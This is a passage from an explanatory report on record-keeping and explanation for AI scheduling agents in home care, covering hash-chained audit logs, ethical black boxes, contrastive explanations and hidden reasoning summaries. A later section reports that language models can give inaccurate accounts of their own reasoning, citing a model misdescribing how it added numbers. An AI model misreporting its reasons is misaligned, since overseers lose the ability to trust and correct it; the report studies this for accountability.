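The company that develops an agent and the agency that deploys it each control part of the log. The developer has to build in fields for inputs, tool calls, results, rejected plans and other details, and give staff a way to read them. The agency has to protect the log, set up alerts and mark which limits are medical. If several agents or companies are involved, whoever runs the system that connects them has to keep the entries linked. In Mr Hale's case, the agent, the optimiser and the approval screen would all have to use the same run number. Each side can easily assume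 that the other has done this work, so the contract should set out these duties.

### How to make tampering visible

After a serious failure, the people who hold the log may have reasons to change it. Nian and colleagues describe four levels of protection:

0. **Editable.** The log is an ordinary database table, and anyone with access can rewrite an entry without leaving a sign.
1. **Append-only.** The system accepts new entries but does not let users delete or reorder old ones. An auditor has to trust that the restriction worked.
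2. **Hash-chained.** Each entry contains a code calculated from the entry before it, so a change to an old entry no longer fits what follows.
3. **Signed.** The system also adds digital signatures, which an outsider can check without relying on the original system.

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing one character produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly find a second text that gives the same one. Here is a chain for Mr Hale's morning, with invented codes of four characters instead of the 64 that a common hash function produces:

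- **Entry 1, 06:13.** The agent changes the limit from 08:30 to 11:00. The software calculates the code a91f from this text.
- **Entry 2, 06:14.** The optimiser returns a new rota. The software adds a91f to the text and calculates 3c70 from the two together.
- **Entry 3, 06:20.** The coordinator approves 14 new times. The software adds 3c70 and calculates e52b.

Suppose someone at the software company later edits entry 1 so that the limit appears to have always been 11:00. The edited text gives a different code, say 7d04, but entry 2 still contains a91f. Anyone who recalculates the codes will find the mismatch.

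Someone who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recalculate every code after it. To detect this, the agency can keep the latest code somewhere the company cannot reach, for instance in an email sent each evening. A rewritten chain would no longer end in the saved code, e52b. The agency can also use the saved code to detect the deletion of the last few entries, which would leave the rest of the chain intact.

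Signatures solve the same problem if the right party holds the key. The system signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But if the software company holds both the log and the secret key, it can rewrite the log and sign it again. Nian and colleagues point out that signing a log after an incident protects it only from then on and cannot show that nobody had changed it earlier.

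None of this ensures that an entry is true. If the agent wrongly recorded at 06:13 that the care plan allowed 11:00, a signed hash chain would preserve the error.

### Do such records slow an agent down, and can lost ones be recovered?

Nian and colleagues measured the delay added by their own program, Aegis, which sits between the language model and its tools. Aegis checks each call against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of them. A language model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so an operator would not notice the delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had put together and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls.

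Speed is therefore a poor reason not to keep records, but the test did not show that an investigator could reach the right verdict from them. Nian and colleagues have not fully audited a working system. Aegis stores each tool's inputs and outputs, so it would capture both 08:30 and 11:00 if the agent used tools to read the care plan and edit the visit. It does not record the full chain of people and programs behind an action.

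Their evidence that existing agents keep poor records is weaker. They scanned the code of six open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of them rated critical. They argue that software without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. That is plausible, but a program can accept unsafe input and still record it accurately. The scanner also placed only 134 of the 617 findings in its highest confidence category. When the researchers ran a newer version on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, it reported 680 problems and then classed 615 of them as probable false alarms.

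The third experiment tested what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. It used a method that slightly alters a model's choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor with the key can use these patterns to work out which agent wrote each passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of the text correctly.

When the researchers removed every label that identified an agent, accuracy fell sharply to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. A random guess among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The other methods scored below that, so the task may have been harder than picking one agent from the group, but an investigator could hardly rely on the result.

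The method also has to be running before anything goes wrong. In Mr Hale's case, it might show that the agent wrote "start by 11:00", which nobody disputes, but it could not recover the 08:30 limit if no surviving text contained it.

### Which existing formats could hold these records?

An agency can keep its logs in an existing format. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, describes a run as a series of timed operations, each linked to the one that started it. Its conventions for AI agents add standard names for the model, the agent and the tools it calls. This format is well suited to recording the sequence of events on Mr Hale's morning. In 2025, however, the conventions made storing the text of prompts and tool calls optional, partly because that text can be sensitive. An agency that left it out would see that the agent edited a visit at 06:13, but not the new limit.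 The conventions also lacked standard fields for the agent's authority and for human approval. Many companies keep records of only a sample of runs, which is enough to find a slow server but could easily leave out the runs involving Mr Hale.

PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, is a way to describe where information came from. It links entities, such as a care plan, to activities, such as re-entering a visit, and to the people, organisations or software involved. A PROV record can show that the rota agent, acting on the agency's behalf, used version 7 of the care plan and version 3 of the rota guide when it set the 11:00 limit, which makes PROV useful for tracing responsibility. But PROV has no specific term for a rejected alternative, and suppliers decide for themselves how much to record, so two suppliers could both follow the standard and leave different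 gaps.

Health organisations often exchange records using FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). Its AuditEvent record type covers who viewed or changed which data and when, mainly for security and privacy checks. Its Provenance type describes how a particular version of a record came about. Provenance can include the sources, the policy, the person or system responsible and a digital signature, so it comes closest to the 06:13 entry. Neither type has a standard field for what the coordinator saw when she approved the changes. A Provenance record must also refer to another record, so it is poorly suited to documenting a call that nobody made.

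The agency would probably do best to record the order of events in OpenTelemetry and changes to Mr Hale's visit in FHIR, using the same run number in both. It would still have to add its own fields for authority, rejected alternatives and what the approval screen showed.

### What robot accidents add

Roboticists have tried out records like these in staged accident investigations. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* describes it as a time-stamped log of the robot's internal state, key decisions and sampled sensor data. The researchers want the law to require one in every robot and some other AI systems.

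*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to an invented case. Rose, an elderly woman who lives with an assistance robot, falls from a chair in her kitchen, and the robot does not raise the alarm. The investigators have 24 hours of data from its black box. The robot kept losing its connection to the hub that relays signals from sensors around the flat, and had no connection when Rose fell. Its own sensors were producing faulty data. It had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably did not understand the problem.

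The log contained no entry for the fall because the robot never detected it, and the investigators could not tell from the log why the sensors were faulty. The likely explanation came from the cleaner, who wiped the robot with disinfectant on her weekly visit, as the retirement complex required. The investigators concluded that the robot had not caused the fall but had failed to report it. Since the researchers invented the accident and all the evidence, the case illustrates their method but cannot show how well it works.

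They then staged the accident with volunteers and a real robot. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes the pilot in April 2022. Five colleagues played the resident, a neighbour, a paramedic, the cleaner and the house manager. Two investigators who didn't know the plot inspected the scene, interviewed the witnesses and studied the robot's data. The witnesses were not always reliable, but the investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. RoboTIPS (2025), the project behind the trial, reports that two other investigators did the same in the full version that July.

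The public account doesn't show what the investigators failed to establish. Winfield withheld the pilot's detailed findings so that the team could reuse the plot. RoboTIPS promised a full report on the July investigation, but no title in the project's list of papers, *publications and useful links*, matches it. Neither account mentions a comparison group that worked without the robot's data, so it is hard to tell how much the black box contributed.

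In a later trial, Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged two accidents in a warehouse (*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, 2024). A worker called Paul wore a powered frame that helped him lift boxes. In the first accident, his colleague Mike fell during a scuffle and accused Paul of pushing him. In the second, a box fell on Paul while he was working alone.

The black box recorded 12 measurements every second, but an unplanned fault meant it missed the signals from Paul's arm muscles. The other data showed no movement of the frame's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike, but the investigators could not be confident of this without the muscle signals. They were confident about the second accident. Every measurement dropped to zero when the box fell, and they took this to mean that the frame had lost power. The organisers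 had in fact disconnected it on purpose. On its own, a row of zeros might also have meant that the recorder had failed.

The scuffle is a physical example of the missing-field problem. Thousands of other readings could not settle whether Paul had pushed Mike.

A black box of this kind would have to keep data for much longer to suit scheduling. It stores only recent data and overwrites the rest. According to Winfield and colleagues, an aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, and one in a car may hold as little as 30 seconds. That is enough for crashes because people usually notice them at once, but scheduling failures can go unnoticed for months, as in Columbus, or for years, as in England.

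### Privacy, retention and the monitoring of staff

A scheduling agent's entries are cheap to keep for a long time because they are mostly text. At 1,000 actions a day and two kilobytes per entry, a year of entries takes up less than one gigabyte. Keeping everything the language model read before each action might take 50 times as much space, which is still affordable. Protecting the information is harder. The 06:13 entry alone contains health information about two people, since it mentions Mr Hale's insulin and Ana's sickness.

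Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR, which require organisations to limit the personal data they hold. They list remedies, including selective recording, restricted access and redaction, but have not shown which would leave enough evidence for an audit. For Mr Hale, the agency could copy the one relevant line of the care plan and refer to the rest by version number. It would then have to keep version 7 after the plan changed so that the reference could still be followed.

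Deleting Ana's sickness message from an entry in a hash chain would break the chain in the same way as tampering. The usual solution is to store the personal text separately and put only its hash in the chain, so that the agency can later delete the text without breaking the chain. However, someone could guess the wording of a short message such as "Ana is sick", calculate the hash and see whether it matches. Adding a long random number to the text before calculating the hash prevents this, as long as the agency deletes the number along with the text.

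The agency also has to keep its own copy of what the agent sent to the language model and received back. The model often runs on a supplier's computers, and suppliers commonly delete their copies within weeks. If the supplier had deleted its copies after 30 days, none would have remained by the time managers in Columbus began their review. Suppliers also withdraw old models, so an investigator may know which version produced the 11:00 limit but be unable to run it again. The agency should keep its records for at least as long as a failure might take to come to light, even if the law requires less.

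Employers can use the same records to watch staff. A log of Mr Hale's morning shows when Ana reported sick, how long the coordinator spent on 14 changes and when Ben arrived. An employer could use it to rank coordinators by speed or to look for carers who are often ill. If the coordinator knows that a quick approval may count against her, she may wait a minute before clicking, and it would then look in the log as if she had checked the changes carefully when she had not.

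Aviation limits who may use safety evidence and for what. Winfield and colleagues explain that information from major air accident investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to punish people or support legal claims. Within airlines, safety teams usually work separately from line managers so that staff feel able to speak openly. By contrast, *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records of groups of agents that would be used both for blame-free learning and for deciding liability and insurance claims. It presents these records as a successor to the ethical black box.

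Using a single record for both purposes avoids rival versions of events, but staff have good reason to worry about who will read it. Mr Hale's family also has a reasonable claim to know what happened, so a home-care agency can't keep the evidence confidential as aviation does. It could leave names out of routine reports, let an investigator see them only after a specific incident, and log who looked. Line managers would not need the coordinator's approval times to run the rota.

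## How can a scheduler show why it chose one plan over another?

A good log of Mr Hale's morning would show that the optimiser received a limit of 11:00 and returned a new rota a minute later, but not why Ben had to visit two other clients first. Recording every step of the search would hardly help, because an optimiser may consider and discard millions of partial schedules, and no single step is the reason for the final schedule. It is more practical to take a schedule the coordinator would have expected, such as one in which Ben visits Mr Hale first, and find out what is wrong with it.

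### The scheduling problem

For each visit *j*, the optimiser needs a duration *d*ⱼ, a latest start *b*ⱼ and a list of the skills the visit requires. For each carer it needs their skills and working hours, and for each pair of addresses *i* and *j* the travel time *t*ᵢⱼ. It then has to choose who makes each visit, in what order, and the time *s*ⱼ at which the visit starts. A simple version has four hard constraints:

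- Exactly one carer makes each visit.
- That carer has every skill the visit requires.
- If a carer goes from visit *i* to visit *j*, then *s*ⱼ ≥ *s*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ + *t*ᵢⱼ. In other words, the carer has to finish one visit and travel before starting the next.
- Every carer starts and finishes within their working hours.

The latest start is a soft constraint here. Each minute of lateness adds *w*ⱼ points, and the optimiser looks for the schedule with the lowest total:

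penalty = sum over all visits of *w*ⱼ × max(0, *s*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ)

The "max" means that an early visit does not offset a late one. The weight *w*ⱼ represents how much a minute of lateness matters to that client, which somebody at the agency or the software company has to judge.

A single carer can make three visits in six different orders, but ten visits in more than 3.6 million. Adding carers increases the number further, so nobody can check a full rota by listing the alternatives.

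The choice of what to minimise affects every later explanation. *Modeling and generating user-centered contrastive explanations* (Lerouge, Gicquel and colleagues, 2024) studies a different version of the problem, for mobile workers such as repair staff. The time limits must be met, but the optimiser may leave tasks out. It first maximises the total length of the completed tasks, then minimises travel. By that measure, a 45-minute cleaning visit counts for more than a 30-minute insulin visit. A home-care agency could be given a truthful explanation that dropping the insulin visit produced the better schedule, and would learn from it that it was using the wrong measure.

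### How to answer "why this and not that?"

To give a contrastive explanation, the software can follow these steps:

1. Load the constraints, weights and other inputs that the optimiser had on the day.
2. Add the alternative the operator names as an extra hard constraint, for instance that Ben visits Mr Hale first.
3. Solve the problem again.
4. Compare the new schedule with the original.

| Result of the second search | What it means | What to tell the operator |
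|---|---|---|
| No schedule exists | The alternative conflicts with hard constraints | A small set of rules that cannot all hold together |
| The penalty is higher | The alternative was possible but worse | How much worse, and for whom |
| The penalty is the same | The original choice was a tie | That either schedule would have done |
| The penalty is lower | The original search stopped too early | The better schedule |

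The alternative may have a lower penalty because the first search was stopped early. Large problems can take hours to solve fully, so people often stop the search once the schedule looks good enough, as the head nurses at Yamanashi do. An operator who asks about an alternative may therefore have spotted an improvement. The second search may also have used different inputs from the first, which is why the agency needs to have kept the originals.

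If no valid schedule exists, the software has to find which rules conflict, and a real rota may have thousands. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, look for a set of rules that cannot all be met together but could be if any one of them were removed. One way to find such a set is to remove rules one at a time. If removing a rule still leaves no valid schedule, the software leaves it out for good. If a schedule becomes possible, the software puts the rule back. The rules that remain at the end are the explanation.

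Every rule in this set is necessary to the conflict, but another set may be shorter. Finding the shortest can take far longer, so Lera-Leri and colleagues accept the one that a commercial optimiser finds quickly. There may also be several separate conflicts, so an operator who resolves the one in the explanation, say by changing a carer's hours, may then find another.

### Ben's morning, worked through

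After his visit to Mrs Ito, Ben can start the next one at 08:30. He has three clients left, and each journey between them takes 15 minutes. Mr Lund's visit takes 45 minutes and should start by 08:30. Mrs Nour's takes 45 minutes and should start by 09:15. Mr Hale's takes 30 minutes, and his latest start is set to 11:00 in the optimiser. The optimiser adds one penalty point for each minute a visit starts late, whoever the client is.

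If Ben sees Mr Lund first, he starts on time and leaves at 09:15. He reaches Mrs Nour 15 minutes late, at 09:30, leaves at 10:15 and reaches Mr Hale at 10:30. The total is 15 points. The table gives the same calculation for all six orders, first with the limit the optimiser received and then with the limit in the care plan.

| Order of visits | Mr Hale's visit starts | Penalty if his limit is 11:00 | Penalty if his limit is 08:30 |
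|---|---|---|---|
| Lund, Nour, Hale | 10:30 | 15 | 135 |
| Lund, Hale, Nour | 09:30 | 60 | 120 |
| Nour, Lund, Hale | 10:30 | 60 | 180 |
| Nour, Hale, Lund | 09:30 | 105 | 165 |
| Hale, Lund, Nour | 08:30 | 105 | 105 |
| Hale, Nour, Lund | 08:30 | 105 | 105 |

Suppose the coordinator asks why Ben did not see Mr Hale first. The software forces that order, solves again and gets 105 points, 90 more than the original rota. It can report that Mr Lund would have waited 45 minutes past his limit and Mrs Nour an hour past hers, whereas in the original rota only Mrs Nour waited past her limit, by 15 minutes. This is all true of the problem the optimiser had to solve, and it makes the decision look sensible, so a busy coordinator might well accept it and close the case.

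With the correct limit, the same rota scores 135 points and the orders with Mr Hale first score 105, the lowest possible. So someone could have reached him in time, and the optimiser would have sent Ben at 08:30 if it had been given that limit. The contrastive explanation did not show this because both schedules it compared used the wrong limit.

To find the error, the coordinator needs a counterfactual about the inputs. If she already suspected the limit, she could try 08:30 herself. Otherwise, the software could search for input changes that would have produced a different rota. Here it would find that Ben's order is best for any limit after 09:45. Between 08:45 and 09:45, the best order puts Mr Hale second, and before 08:45 it puts him first. If she reads that the order depended on a limit later than 09:45, she will probably wonder why an insulin visit had such a late limit.

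An easier safeguard is to print the inputs next to the explanation. "Mr Hale's visit started at 10:30, within his limit of 11:00" gives the coordinator a chance to notice the mistake. Printing the line from the care plan beside it would be better still, because she may have dozens of clients and not remember each limit.

She might also ask why Carla, another carer, did not make the visit. If the software forces Carla to go, no schedule exists, because the visit requires insulin training and Carla has none. This answer would be the same with either limit. However, a contrastive method addresses only the question asked, so this answer doesn't tell the coordinator whether Carla could have taken Mr Lund. If Carla was free and qualified for his visit, Ben could have seen Mr Hale at 08:30 and Mrs Nour at 09:15, both on time.

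The example also shows how much the choice of plan depends on the weights. The two orders with Mr Hale first tie at 105 points, but in one Mr Lund is 45 minutes late and Mrs Nour an hour, while in the other Mr Lund alone is 105 minutes late. The clients may not consider these equally good, even though the scores are the same. If each minute of Mr Lund's lateness added two points, the best order with the correct limit would be Lund, Hale, Nour, and Mr Hale would get his insulin an hour late even with no error in the data. An agency that regards 08:30 as a medical limit should enter it as a hard constraint. On some mornings no schedule will then satisfy every rule, and a person will have to decide what to do, which seems appropriate when a client needs insulin.

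### Answering planners' questions quickly

Lerouge and colleagues began with questions that planners already ask. Clients of DecisionBrain, a French company that sells scheduling software, often get in touch when they notice something odd on the map, such as an employee called Ellen who drives close to a task without doing it. A client might ask, "Why is Ellen not performing task 27 just after task 17?" Someone at DecisionBrain then has to study the schedule to work out a reply.

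The researchers wrote 16 templates for such questions, and the planner fills in the names and task numbers. Each template asks about one of three changes: adding a task to someone's day, swapping one task for another, or reordering the tasks. The software first makes quick checks, such as whether the employee has the skill level for the task. If the change passes, the software looks for a schedule that includes it, obeys the constraints and beats the original. For Ellen, it replies that she could finish task 27 no earlier than 4:37 p.m., but the task is not available after 3:00 p.m.

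When there are many ways to make a change, a full proof that none of them works could be very long, so the software presents the alternative that comes closest to working and explains what is wrong with it. This is easier to follow, but the planner has to trust that the others are worse. Lerouge and colleagues also keep explanations easy to follow by preferring a conflict they can describe in a few sentences, even if it includes unnecessary rules.

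The researchers tested the speed of their method on 96 schedules based on DecisionBrain's data, with 17 to 80 employees and 55 to 2,014 tasks. For 13 of the 16 question templates, the software always finished, on average in less than a quarter of a second. The other three let it reorder an employee's whole day, which creates far more possibilities. Between 9% and 30% of those questions had no answer after 15 seconds, when they stopped the program. The researchers did not test whether planners understood the answers or found them useful.

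The software is fast partly because most of the templates change only one employee's day. When it reports that no better schedule exists, it has ruled out only schedules close to the current one. For example, moving Mr Lund to Carla and Mr Hale to the start of Ben's morning changes two people's days, so a search limited to Ben's day would miss it. The method of Lera-Leri and colleagues lets the rest of the schedule change freely, so a negative answer rules out every possible schedule, but the search can take longer.

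Lerouge and colleagues had earlier built a tool that searches for counterfactuals, which are small changes to the inputs, within ranges the user sets, that would make an alternative possible. In one of their examples, Ellen could take on an extra task if another task became available at 12:29 p.m. instead of 12:30. A planner could probably arrange that with a phone call. They now suggest giving the contrastive answer first and the counterfactual second, so that a planner learns why something is impossible and then what would make it possible. Searching for counterfactuals can be slow, however, because almost any input might be the one to change.

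*Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (2022) describes a system for workforce schedules at J.P. Morgan that explains why an employee did not get a shift or day they had requested. Participants in a test preferred these explanations to human-written ones.

### Schedules as arguments

Another approach represents a schedule as a set of arguments that can attack one another. *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling (Full Paper with Proofs)* (Čyras, Letsios and colleagues, 2018) treats each possible assignment as an argument, such as "nurse 1 does job 2". This attacks "nurse 2 does job 2", because only one nurse can do the job. A schedule is valid if none of its arguments attack each other and together they attack every argument outside it. Assigning two nurses to a job creates an attack inside the schedule, while assigning none leaves an argument outside it unattacked. In either case, the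 software can identify the assignment at fault and fill in a sentence about it.

The same method can show that a schedule is inefficient. Suppose three jobs take one, two and one hours. Nurse 1 does the first two and nurse 2 does the third, so nurse 1 works three hours and nurse 2 works one. If nurse 2 also took the first job, both would finish after two hours. The software changes the pattern of attacks to reflect this and generates an explanation that moving the first job to nurse 2 would shorten the longest shift. Managers can also fix decisions in advance, for example because a nurse is ill or has volunteered for a task, and the software will flag any assignment that contradicts them.

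Čyras and colleagues prove that such an explanation exists whenever a schedule fails one of their tests, and that a computer can find it quickly even when there are many jobs. They achieve this by testing whether a schedule is efficient, which is a weaker condition than being the best. A schedule is efficient if no single move or swap of jobs would shorten the longest shift. Suppose one nurse has two 60-minute jobs, and another has two of 30 minutes and two of 20. They work for 120 and 100 minutes, and no single move or swap helps. But if the first nurse trades a 60-minute job for a 30-minute and a 20-minute one, both finish after 110 minutes. The software would call the original schedule efficient, and a manager could easily take that to mean it was the best available.

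The 2018 method covers neither travel nor the order of visits, which are essential in home care. Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)*, added travel, skills and equipment, and tested a tool with 28 employees of Terranova, which makes software for utility companies. The employees had to repair faulty schedules, half of them by hand and half with the tool. They answered 54% of the questions correctly by hand and 74% with the tool, and the median time per question fell from 368 seconds to 71.

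These figures probably overstate the benefit of the explanations a little. The tool also suggested changes and calculated their effects, so the gain may have come from that. The researchers also counted a schedule as correct if it passed the tool's own checks. On one question, the tool recommended a schedule that was not the best, and everyone who answered gave a figure that was optimal by the tool's standards. On another, a job needed two pieces of equipment that belonged to different workers. Because an explanation method can only suggest the kinds of change its designers built in, the tool kept suggesting that someone move the job when the solution was to move the equipment, and only 29% of respondents produced a correct schedule.

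### Explaining a system of rules

Software that follows rules is easier to explain, because when an expected action doesn't happen, it was ruled out at a definite point. *Explaining The Operation of A Home Care System* (Turner, 2015) adds an explanation facility to ACCENT, a research system that controls devices and sends alerts in older people's homes. ACCENT does not schedule visits, but it is one of the few systems of this kind that care workers have tried.

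Each of its rules has a trigger, a condition and an action. If the sensor in the bed reports that someone has got up, and it is night, the system turns on the toilet light. Users can also set goals, such as comfort or low energy use, and decide how important each one is. When something happens, ACCENT finds the rules with that trigger, checks their conditions, selects the rules that best serve the goals, and resolves any conflicts between the remaining actions. It keeps a history of each stage, which lets a carer ask three kinds of question:

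- What has happened to this rule? The rule "Avoid cold house" might have had its trigger three times, but have taken effect only twice because its condition did not hold on the third occasion.
- What would happen if? A carer can enter that the porch door opens at 1:15 a.m. ACCENT processes this as if it were real and replies that it would speak a reminder to go back to bed and turn on the lights in the lounge and kitchen.
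- Why did the system do this, or not do it? If the heating is not on "warm", the answer might be that a later rule changed it to "hot".

If an action didn't happen, there may have been no rule for it, the rule's condition may have been false, another rule may have blocked it, or something else may have served the goals better. In the last case, ACCENT chooses by weighted scores, much as an optimiser does. It might leave the air conditioning off because the user has given saving energy too much weight relative to comfort. Knowing this, the user can change the balance, which makes the explanation more useful than the one a coordinator usually gets from a rota system.

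Turner tested the facility with five people who worked in care, only one of whom had significant knowledge of computing. After an introduction that averaged 31 minutes, they answered nine questions about what the system had done or would do. They took 14 minutes on average and scored 95% for accuracy. This is encouraging, but the sample was very small, and no one tried to answer the questions without the facility for comparison. One participant pointed out that "goal" and "policy", the system's word for a rule, already have other meanings in care.

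ACCENT keeps its history only for a period the user sets. Turner thought questions about actions more than about a day old would not be meaningful. A day may be long enough for a heater, but it would be far too short for appointments.

Vocabulary is a more general problem. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for turning an agent's logs into plain sentences. It applies to an older type of agent, programmed with explicit beliefs and goals. To explain an event, the method selects only the earlier events that led to it. The framework has separate levels of explanation for programmers, system designers and end users. For a programmer, the entry for 06:13 might mention a changed field in a database, while for an end user it would say that Mr Hale's insulin visit could now start as late as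 11:00. The prototype produces the first two levels but not the end-user level a coordinator needs, because that requires knowledge of the work that the logs don't contain.

### Language models as an interface to the optimiser

Question templates are reliable but awkward. A language model lets the coordinator ask questions in her own words. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes the usual design, applied to planning deliveries and stock. The language model turns a what-if question into a small piece of code that alters the original optimisation problem. The optimiser solves the altered problem, and the language model puts the result into words. To guide the model, the designers prepare many sample questions, each with the correct code.

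The experiments of Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest why this division of work is necessary. In March 2025, they asked GPT-4o, then a leading model, why a student's degree plan had a course called Programming Fundamentals in semester 2 and not in semester 3. Semester 3 would have been just as good. GPT-4o had the plan and all the course data, but it replied that the change would violate the order in which students have to take their courses. The researchers attributed this to a tendency to accept whatever a question assumes, in this case that there was a reason for not using semester 3. Today's models are much stronger and probably make this mistake less often, but an optimiser can settle the question with a calculation.

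Their own method uses the language model only for the last step. Fixed templates turn the question into a constraint. The software then adds a constraint that the new plan be at least as good as the original, and checks whether any plan satisfies all the constraints. If one does, the alternative was equally good. If none does, the software finds a set of constraints that conflict. The alternative is possible but worse if that set includes the added constraint on quality, and impossible if it doesn't.

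Eight rules together made it impossible to place Programming Fundamentals in semester 4. A compulsory operating systems course runs only in autumn and requires one of two other courses first. Those two run only in spring, and both require Programming Fundamentals. A student who took Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, a spring semester, could not take either of them until semester 6, which would leave no autumn for operating systems before the degree ended. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the eight rules as a plain list, its explanation of why the course was not in semester 4 mentioned three of them. It mentioned all eight when they also told it which rules were connected.

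They repeated this comparison with 65 questions about degree plans and 65 about project schedules. With the connections, explanations contained 84% of the relevant reasons for the degree plans and 85% for the projects, compared with 64% and 69% with the plain list. The difference appeared mainly in conflicts with five or more rules. A list was enough for conflicts with fewer rules, such as the one about Carla's training.

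Even the better explanations left out about one reason in six. Every rule in the set is necessary to the conflict, so an explanation that omits one doesn't fully show why the alternative fails. The score also counts only the reasons an explanation mentions, so a false sentence would not lower it. The texts were also hard to read. By a standard readability formula, the explanations of degree plans required about 21 years of education, more than most people with a master's degree have. For a coordinator, a plain list of the conflicting rules might be safer and easier to read.

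A coordinator has good reason to want to know whether seeing Mr Hale first would have made Mrs Nour five minutes late or an hour late. The second search provides these figures anyway, and the software can present them in minutes per client. Lera-Leri and colleagues also chose not to calculate how much worse an alternative would be, because they held that people do not want numerical comparisons in explanations. That may be true of penalty points, which mean little to anyone outside the software company.

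Most of the explanations would be quick enough to use during a conversation. For the project schedules, the median time to find the conflicting rules was 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds to solve the original problem. More than three-quarters took less than a minute.

The greatest risk in letting people ask questions freely is that the language model will mistranslate them. In the tests by Goel and colleagues, models sometimes mistranslated whole scheduling problems. A single question is much shorter and should be easier to translate, but an error in it is hard to notice. Suppose the coordinator types, "Why wasn't Mr Hale's visit earlier?", meaning by 08:30. The model turns this into a constraint that Ben sees Mr Hale before Mrs Nour. With the 11:00 limit, the best schedule that meets this constraint has a penalty of 60 points, and Ben reaches Mr Hale at 09:30. The software replies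 that an earlier visit would have added 45 minutes of lateness for other clients. That is correct for the constraint it used, but a visit by 08:30 would have added 90 minutes.

To guard against this, the software should display the constraint in plain words above the answer, for example "Ben visits Mr Hale before Mrs Nour", and let her correct it. Fixed templates avoid most such misunderstandings, but they let her ask only the questions their designers expected, which may not include whether Carla could have taken Mr Lund.

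## Can an agent's own account of its reasons be trusted?

The coordinator can recalculate the optimiser's part in Mr Hale's late visit, but not the agent's, because a language model has no penalty score for her to compare. She can ask the agent why it changed the limit, and it might cite the rota guide's rule that morning visits start by 11:00. The guide does contain that rule, but it may have had nothing to do with the change.

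### Where an agent's reasons come from

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. For each one, it runs a very large calculation on all the text it has received and written so far. Nobody at a home-care agency could read that calculation. The coordinator can only read text the model writes, and how far to trust that text depends partly on when the model wrote it and what information it was working from.

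Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence the action, and on a long problem the model may depend on it. But the model can leave out things that affect the result. It could settle on 11:00 during the computation that produces a single word, then mention the rota guide only because a reason usually comes next.

An explanation requested afterwards is further from the decision than one given at the time. The model writes a likely answer based on the question and whatever the software has kept of the conversation. If the coordinator asks the next day, the model may have only a few saved notes from which to infer a reason, much as an outsider would.

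*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) shows that a model can give a wrong account of how it reached an answer. Researchers at Anthropic traced the calculations inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which is a valid way to add but not the one it had used.

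Models may have a little access to their own workings. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey planted a concept in the internal calculations of several Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, which is surprising but too unreliable to base an incident report on.

The coordinator may also see a summary of the agent's reasoning, usually written by a second model, while the supplier keeps the full text hidden. If the summary for 06:13 reads "Updated visit details and prepared the rota", she can't tell whether the 08:30 limit was raised and dismissed in the full text or never appeared there.

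### What suppliers let customers see and keep

The main suppliers began hiding their models' full reasoning text well before agents became common in care. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it withheld the raw text, partly to protect its competitive advantage and partly so that its staff could monitor reasoning that nobody had trained to look acceptable. By 2025, according to its developer documentation, customers could request summaries. Google offered similar "thought summaries" for its Gemini models. Anthropic returned the full text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 but switched to summaries for most customers with the Claude 4 models that May.

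All three companies could also return the hidden reasoning in encrypted form. A customer could store the encrypted block and send it back so that the model could continue its work. An agency that kept these blocks would have an archive that looked complete but that only the supplier could read. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, returned its R1 model's full reasoning and published the model, so a customer could run R1 on its own computers and keep all of the reasoning.

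These terms vary between models, so an agency has to check them for the exact model in its product. Most agencies will buy from a rota software company rather than the model's supplier, and that company may receive summaries and discard them. The contract should specify which reasoning text the agency gets, whether it is the original or a summary, and how long the software company keeps it. An agency with only a summary should label it as one in the trace, or an investigator may treat a missing reason as proof that the agent never considered it.

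### The shop that closed for three days

A San Francisco experiment produced an unusually public record of an agent that managed staff and answered questions about its decisions. In April 2026, Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents in real businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market and put an agent named Luna in charge. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the founders signed the lease, put $100,000 in a bank account and told Luna to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, interviewed applicants, hired staff and set their shifts.

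Within two weeks of opening, the shop had closed for three days because of errors in the rota. *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) reports that Luna had mistakenly scheduled nobody for three days. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna had also lost the rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. None of these reports explains how the rota went wrong. The cause might have been a failed tool call, a note that the software did not load, or a misreading of dates, and each would need a different fix.

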